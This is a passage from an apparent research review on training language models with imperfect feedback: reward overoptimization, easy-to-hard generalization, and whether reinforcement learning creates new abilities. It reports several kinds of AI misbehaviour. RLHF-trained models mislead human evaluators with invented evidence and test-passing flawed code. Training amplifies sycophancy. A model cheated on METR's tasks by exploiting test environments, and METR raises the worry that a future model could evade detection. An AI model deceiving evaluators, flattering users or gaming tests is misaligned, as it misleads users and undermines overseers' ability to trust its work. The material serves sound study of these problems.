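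with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the growing damage. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning score at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. Choosing among about 150 answers gives $d = 2$, where the gold score peaks with a gain of one standard deviation. Choosing among 22,000 answers gives $d = 3$ and a gain of only 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ and falls to zero at $d \approx 7.4$.

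Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

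Random errors in the proxy probably do not explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is

$$\text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of true score}}{\text{variance of true score} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

With equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises whenever the proxy's score does. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep favouring length after it had stopped helping.

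Some training methods adjust the language model directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A simple quadratic curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in the score.

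Aouad and colleagues address a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the results depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2\rho M)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\rho$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit explains why the gain initially grows in proportion to $d$. The second means that the amount of optimisation that $M$ comparisons can justify grows only with the logarithm of $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

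They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise had reversed a third of the preference labels. With the smallest proxy, however, this curve could not be distinguished from one that grows with $\log M$. The experiments also used best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning, and no people judged the answers.

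### When people are the supervisors

A gold model's standards stay the same however persuasive an answer is, but people's may not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers checked the choices against reliable answers and the programs against full sets of tests.

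For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on judgments of similar arguments and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too little human data for programming, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten computing and engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

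Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people approved the model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
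| Reading | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness does not explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

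The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Those tests had not been part of training, so what the model had learned also worked on new evaluators. A probe of the model's internal activations detected wrong programs little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

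The study used models with 7 billion parameters, only two kinds of task and strict time limits. More time or better tools might help people resist, though annotators who produce large amounts of training data usually work quickly too.

People also reward some errors because they like them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts a study by Sharma and colleagues which found that people more often preferred responses that matched a user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can amplify such a preference. Suppose a model endorses users' mistaken beliefs in a share $s$ of its answers, and that these answers score $g$ higher on average than the others. In the simple model of training used above, $s$ at first changes at the rate

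$$s(1-s)\,g.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $g = 0.5$, the share begins to rise by eight percentage points per unit of training. The direction of change depends only on the sign of $g$, so even a slight average preference for agreement pushes the model towards flattery. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such reward gaps were common, and that the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. This is consistent with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, although that update involved several changes at once.

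### Learning what the supervisor would say

In these experiments, students learned particular habits that their supervisors overrated. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a student that learns to predict its supervisor's judgment in general. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked good whatever had really happened. The model may contain information about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the footage.

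The developers therefore train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They can train it only on cases where people are able to label the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator finds what the model's internal state represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

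As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers and receive the same score. When someone has tampered with the cameras, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Adding more training cases that people judge correctly would not separate the two.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong because what they saw deceived them. A perfect simulator matches every label, while a perfect translator matches only 9,900. The two reporters differ only on the 100 mislabelled cases, where the simulator scores better, so a developer who picks the reporter with the higher score will pick the wrong one.

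Some proposals try to favour the translator without extra labels. One rewards reporters whose answers depend on the details of the model's internal state, since a simulator needs only the footage. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what that state represents.

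The argument shows that a simulator would fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Each update adjusts computations the student already has, so the result also depends on where the student starts. If a pretrained model has a clear representation of the truth, learning to report it may require less change than learning to predict each of the labeller's mistakes.

The weak-to-strong experiments give this reply some support, since pretrained students did not fully copy their supervisors' errors. But those supervisors were small language models. The concern about imitation saliency is that a large model may find people's mistakes much easier to predict, so the reply is weakest for the students that predict people best.

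The programs that passed the evaluators' own tests add to this worry, because the model learned to pass simple tests from a crude imitation of human checking, and this also worked on real people. This does not show that the model was simulating anyone, since passing simple tests works on many kinds of evaluator. Using language models as judges instead of people may not solve the problem, because capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

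### One model, three time horizons

Evaluations of a model's abilities are open to the same kind of error. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a 50% time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), not how long the model itself runs.

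METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
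| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. METR considers none of the three robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating escaped detection, or too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading systems.

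The evaluation does not show whether imperfect rewards in training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often it occurs. The report is not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve it, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because training might have taught that model to evade detection. It says that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

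## Does imperfect feedback create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's score by a wide margin, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly has not. In this view, known as elicitation, a trained model's reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", and training only makes the model use them more reliably. Awano and Suzuki take a similar view of weak-to-strong training.

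On the acquisition view, training can also produce abilities the base model lacked. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning "creates new capabilities rather than just reweighting existing ones" if the model already has the component skills.

The two views predict different results for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and its trained version on 60%, the trained model leads by 59 points with one attempt each. With 256 attempts each, the base model has a 92% chance of at least one success, and the lead shrinks to eight points. The base model should catch up like this on nearly every problem if training only elicits abilities, but if training creates them, the trained model should stay ahead on some problems even with as many attempts as researchers can run.

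The test is less decisive when successes are very rare. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. After 256 straight failures, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. They ran similar comparisons for code and for questions about images, starting from models already trained to follow instructions. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

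They also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

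The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

A model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so further training can take a model beyond its base model's range. Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, on only two problems.

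Errors in the feedback may make the narrowing worse. When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answer keys, it beat the base model for every number of attempts they tested. With wrong answer keys, it beat the base model only when allowed a single attempt, and was up to 6.1% worse with more.

A model that scores lower after training, even when given many attempts, may still know how to solve the problems it misses. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces the loss on arithmetic problems to the first few steps of a solution. Training made the model less likely to start alternative solutions, but did not make it worse at the arithmetic that followed. A prompt that supplies the opening step may therefore recover some of the lost solutions.

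### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. A base model gives more varied answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to be right by luck.

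Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case.

Hand checks can miss errors, though. The paper prints a base-model solution to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. The final answer, 73, is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out $437 + 2 \times 234$ as 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel when it subtracts.

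Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had a smaller language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up with enough attempts when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

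Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after flawed reasoning, and $c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$, a sound attempt has an average advantage of 0.97 and a flawed one −0.24. A verifier that checks only final answers can therefore still improve the reasoning.

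This is evidence against the claim that training only improves the hit rate, but it doesn't show that the model gained a new ability. The formula describes how sound reasoning becomes more common in a model that already produces it sometimes. The judge also required complete solutions, so a base model could have been marked down for skipping valid steps it was able to produce. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on code, where lucky guesses are a poor explanation because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

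### Longer training and more samples

Another reply is that researchers had stopped training too early. ProRL, a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues, runs reinforcement learning for much longer on many kinds of task. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, and the method periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so that the model can keep changing. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training extended the range of problems their model could solve, especially on tasks where the base model had been weak.

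*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models question by question, allowing thousands of attempts on most questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

Some large improvements came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the base model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number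 of attempts tested.

Lucky guesses also make losses harder to count. With 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the base model solved 93.3% and ProRL 83.3%, but that many random guesses would solve almost all of them. Wu and colleagues found that the trained models' final answers were less varied in every comparison, so part of the decline could come from fewer lucky guesses. The gains are harder to explain by luck, since the trained model made fewer different guesses.

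More samples per problem may help when more training steps do not. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Continuing with 16 samples per problem barely changed its average mathematics score, from 61.69 to 62.02, while using 512 samples brought further gains. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, a group of 16 samples has about an 8% chance of including a success, compared with 92% for a group of 512.

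### Can training reach an answer the model never gives?

If every answer in a group fails, the reward produces no update. So if a model never samples a correct answer, training has none to strengthen. Researchers call this the support argument, after the mathematical term for the set of outcomes with probability above zero.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every finite text some probability, so the argument, taken literally, rules out nothing. The practical obstacle is how long it can take to sample a correct answer. If one turns up once in a million attempts, a developer who samples 16 answers at a time needs 62,500 groups, on average, to see it.

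But the argument treats each problem separately, while training changes weights that the model uses for all of them. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the model gets each step right 1% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. A developer can start with one-step problems, which the model solves about once in a hundred attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 50%, and the model can still perform the steps in sequence, it will solve the original problem 12.5% of the time. A group of 16 attempts then has an 88% chance of including at least one success.

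Partial credit can have the same effect by rewarding each completed step of the long problem. Repeating the process extends the effect, since each round starts with a model that can already solve harder problems. Under Li and Liu's criterion, which is based on what a model can reach with a finite amount of sampling, the result is a new ability, even though the model could already perform every step.

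It is doubtful that a model can combine steps it has learned separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests this on tasks about data structures. Qwen3-4B-Instruct needed practice on combined tasks to learn to combine skills, because training on the separate skills was not enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a third of the basic skills from reinforcement learning, and the model did not recover them by itself. Adding these skills back in isolation did little for longer combinations, but adding back combined examples worked much better. A curriculum for the three-step problem would therefore need two-step problems too.

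With suitable practice, models can produce combinations they have not seen in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The experimenters removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B + C$, along with its four-number extensions. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned the missing patterns from the remaining puzzles, first the short one and then the longer ones. The base model could already write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Through training, it mainly learned when to use them.

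*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* reports when reinforcement learning teaches a model a new ability. One model learned the component skills first, and reinforcement learning then taught it to combine information from the prompt with memorised facts. It still outperformed the version from before reinforcement learning when both were given 512 attempts. When the starting model had already learned the combined task from examples, it matched the reinforcement-trained version within 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had only made an existing ability more reliable.

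*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary training data by joining existing problems into harder ones, and reports better pass@k for models of several sizes. However, its tests allowed at most 32 attempts. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts would have only a 28% chance of solving it within 32, so these results can't show whether training created new abilities or brought out existing ones.

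Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a curriculum specifically for problems on which every attempt fails. It has three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, half of which it solves rarely and half never.
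3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 test problems, and 226 of these became solvable. The published totals also imply that 38 previously solvable problems went unsolved.

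The experiment suggests that a few good examples can make later rewards much more useful. It does not show what rewards alone can create, because the teacher's solutions gave the models information that the rewards did not contain. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting or answer length. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.7% on MATH-500 in this study, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the same model.

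### What Go shows about sparse feedback

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, is the clearest case of a system acquiring an ability from sparse feedback. It began with random moves and no human games to learn from, then improved by playing against itself:

1. A neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates which player will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network suggested.
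3. The game continues in this way until the rules determine a winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner and to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach for chess, shogi and Go. Neither system was pretrained, so pretraining can't explain these results.

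Self-play avoids groups of attempts that all fail, because even a game between two random players has a winner and so provides a success to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay winnable but not trivial. A weak language model attempting a very hard mathematics problem may fail every time, which leaves it no success to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero is still a limited precedent for learning from imperfect feedback. Game results are sparse but always correct, so it provides no evidence about learning from wrong or biased judgements. The search can also use the rules to calculate the exact position after each move, which gives the network a detailed target on every turn. AlphaZero's competence was not general either, since it trained a separate network for each game.

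Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so learning from random text would be hopeless. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but it also keeps most samples close to what the model has already learned.

Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, adapts self-play to language models. One model both invents short programming puzzles and solves them. A puzzle may require it to predict a program's output, find a suitable input or reconstruct the program. Running the code supplies the correct answer. The model gets a larger reward for inventing a puzzle that it often fails to solve, but no reward if it always fails, so the puzzles tend to stay difficult but solvable. Zhao and colleagues reported better results in coding and mathematics than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of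 human-written examples.

Absolute Zero therefore has close substitutes for the exact rules and well-matched opponents of Go. But it starts from a pretrained model, so a higher score could still come from bringing out abilities the model already had. A later method, R-Zero, drops the code and treats the model's most common answer as correct. This extends self-play to questions that no program can check, but brings back the risk that training will reinforce the model's common mistakes.

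### How much can one bit teach?

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information on average. At a 1% pass rate, it averages about 0.08 bits because failures are predictable. Each success carries 6.6 bits, while each failure carries about 0.014.

This limits how fast a model can learn from the reward. Suppose one of a million equally plausible strategies works best. Identifying it takes about 20 bits of information, which requires at least 20 attempts if half of them pass, or about 250 if one in a hundred does. Real training needs many more because each update uses the information inefficiently. A single worked solution can convey all 20 bits, which helps explain why a few of them made such a difference to the curriculum.

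The limit applies to each attempt, so the total can grow over training. A million attempts at a 1% pass rate could supply about 80,000 bits, and each reward becomes more informative as the pass rate rises towards 50%. In self-play between equal opponents, the pass rate stays near 50% throughout.

A model can also learn more than its rewards contain, because it can work out the consequences of information it already has. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games amount to at most 0.6 megabytes. In principle, the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so the program mostly needed calculation rather than more information. The search did that calculation, and training stored its output in the network. Similarly, a mathematical proof follows from axioms the model may already know.

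An agent can learn things from its environment that are in neither its reward nor its pretraining data. Suppose a coding agent calls a library function by its old name, but the latest version has renamed it. The program fails, the agent finds the new name in the documentation, and the corrected program passes its tests. Training then makes the agent more likely to use the new name in future programs. The agent got the name from the documentation, since the reward provided at most one bit of information. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of extended interaction as a way past the limits they found. This learning still depends on the verifier, because if the agent writes a program that merely hides the error and the tests pass it, training will reinforce that instead.

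## Does training on tasks that are easy to check carry over to tasks that are not?

Developers can easily check answers to school mathematics and short programs, but not most of the work they want models to do. Whether training on the easily checked tasks helps with the rest depends on two kinds of transfer. A model trained on easy algebra might get better at hard algebra, or at a different kind of task, such as explaining a legal dispute. General competence needs both. Without transfer to harder problems, training stops helping at about the point where supervisors can no longer judge the work. A model that improves only at the kind of task it was trained on remains a specialist, like each of AlphaZero's separate networks for chess and Go.

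A problem can be hard to solve but easy to check, like a sudoku, or easy to solve but hard to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) selects mathematics problems whose correct answers can take so many forms that a rule-based checker cannot reliably recognise them, whether or not the problems are hard to solve.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after showing them easy examples, hard examples or none. They measured the result with the supervision gap recovered:

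$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}.$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the untrained student's score as its baseline.

The researchers mainly used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, and either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or trained the model on 160. The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but recovery fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74%, compared with 57% for prompts with third-grade examples.

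This matters for weak supervision because people label easy questions more reliably than hard ones. When Hase and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the easy data and 20% of the hard data, training on the easy data gave better results on college questions than training on the hard data.

However, the model that learned from hard examples saw equally few of them, so its score sets a low standard for comparison. The experiment shows that easy examples are about as good as hard ones at bringing out what a model already knows. Hase and colleagues don't claim to have taught the model new skills, and they could not rule out that the test questions were in its pretraining data.

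Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered each question, using a formula from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

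A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The researchers then sorted six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one band at a time and tested it on the others. Models improved most on neighbouring bands. The improvement shrank as the gap widened, and eventually the models did worse than before training. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. Burns and colleagues had found a similar limit in chess, where training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest ones.

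The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, so a few examples probably had less to bring out. Full fine-tuning on a narrow band can also damage a model in ways that a prompt can't. Four of Kordi and colleagues' six datasets have at most 132 questions per band, so individual scores are imprecise, but the pattern recurs across seven models.

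Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models, and they treat this as a weakness of the earlier work. But a developer who relies on human graders needs to know which questions people can label correctly, and the human measure of difficulty is the relevant one for that purpose. The model-based measure is a better guide to how far a model's own ability extends.

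### Evaluators that learned on easy problems

Recognising a good solution is often easier than writing one, so an evaluator might transfer to hard problems better than a problem-solver does. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Using only levels 1 to 3, they trained one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to judge each step. They then used the evaluator on levels 4 and 5.

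One use of the evaluator is weighted voting. The first model writes many solutions, the evaluator scores each, and the answer with the highest total score wins. If two solutions arrive at 12 with scores of 0.3 each, and one arrives at 15 with a score of 0.9, then 15 wins, although more solutions arrived at 12. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory exercises picked one of 16 programs written by Code Llama 34B for each problem. This solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program.

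The evaluator was much less useful as a reward for reinforcement learning. The best 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 34.0% on a 500-problem test, just ahead of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But its score on the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The published percentages imply that it solved 26 more problems, of which three were hard. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, with no evaluator, had already gained one of those three. With a weaker starting model, the full method solved only seven more of the 262 hard problems. The headline result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can learn to solve problems that nobody can check.

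Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a more recent test, using trust functions with Qwen3 models, which were released in 2025. In mathematics, they trained the function to recognise correct answers on MATH, then used it to choose training labels on OMNI-MATH, a harder set. Only 69% of the labels it kept were correct, compared with 98% on multiple-choice questions. Students trained on them still achieved 89% to 92.5% of the improvement that correct labels brought. Students trained on labels chosen at random, with easy and hard problems balanced, achieved 72.5% to 84.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the trust function carrying over to harder problems.

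The difficulty of training problems seems to matter less when feedback is dense. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and a stronger teacher model gives it a target for every token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used this method with either grade-school problems or extremely hard ones, and the students' final average scores differed by less than two points. The teacher can supply useful targets even on problems it rarely solves. Because the method needs a stronger teacher, it doesn't help a developer whose student is already the strongest model available.

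### From mathematics to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct final answers. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four benchmarks. The fine-tuned model in the table learned from solutions with long reasoning.

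| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for the last figure in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

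Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but only reinforcement learning also improved its average performance on other tasks. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0%. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models and found the same difference across sizes and model families.

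Transfer to other reasoning tasks is narrower than it looks from the averages, because one planning benchmark inflates them. Both models gained more than 50 points on that benchmark, where the untrained model scored 10.7%. Without it, supervised fine-tuning improved the average by one point and reinforcement learning by about ten. Some of the losses may also be exaggerated. The fine-tuned model's score on a test of recognising made-up claims was 2.3%, so low that it probably gave many answers in the wrong format.

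Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce text it already writes, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards another model's text. The fine-tuned model's word choices did change more, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The changes in internal representations are weaker evidence, because on non-reasoning tasks the shift was 38.2 on the researchers' scale after fine-tuning and 36.9 after reinforcement learning, a small difference compared with the 32-point gap in scores.

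Even with reinforcement learning, gains in mathematics do not always carry over well, as Rahman and colleagues found with Llama models.

### Does it reach open-ended work?

None of Huan's benchmarks measures the quality of long, free-form answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Where and What to Reward?*, varying the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. The reward came either from a verifier with access to the correct answers or from a reward model trained on human preferences, without that access.

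AlpacaEval has a language model judge which of two responses to the same open-ended request is better. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length. The last two columns show the scores from two different judges.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 judge | AlpacaEval, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | – |
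| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 11.4 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | – |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 21.9 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation about half as much as training on chat did. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts still did worse than the chat-trained model, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

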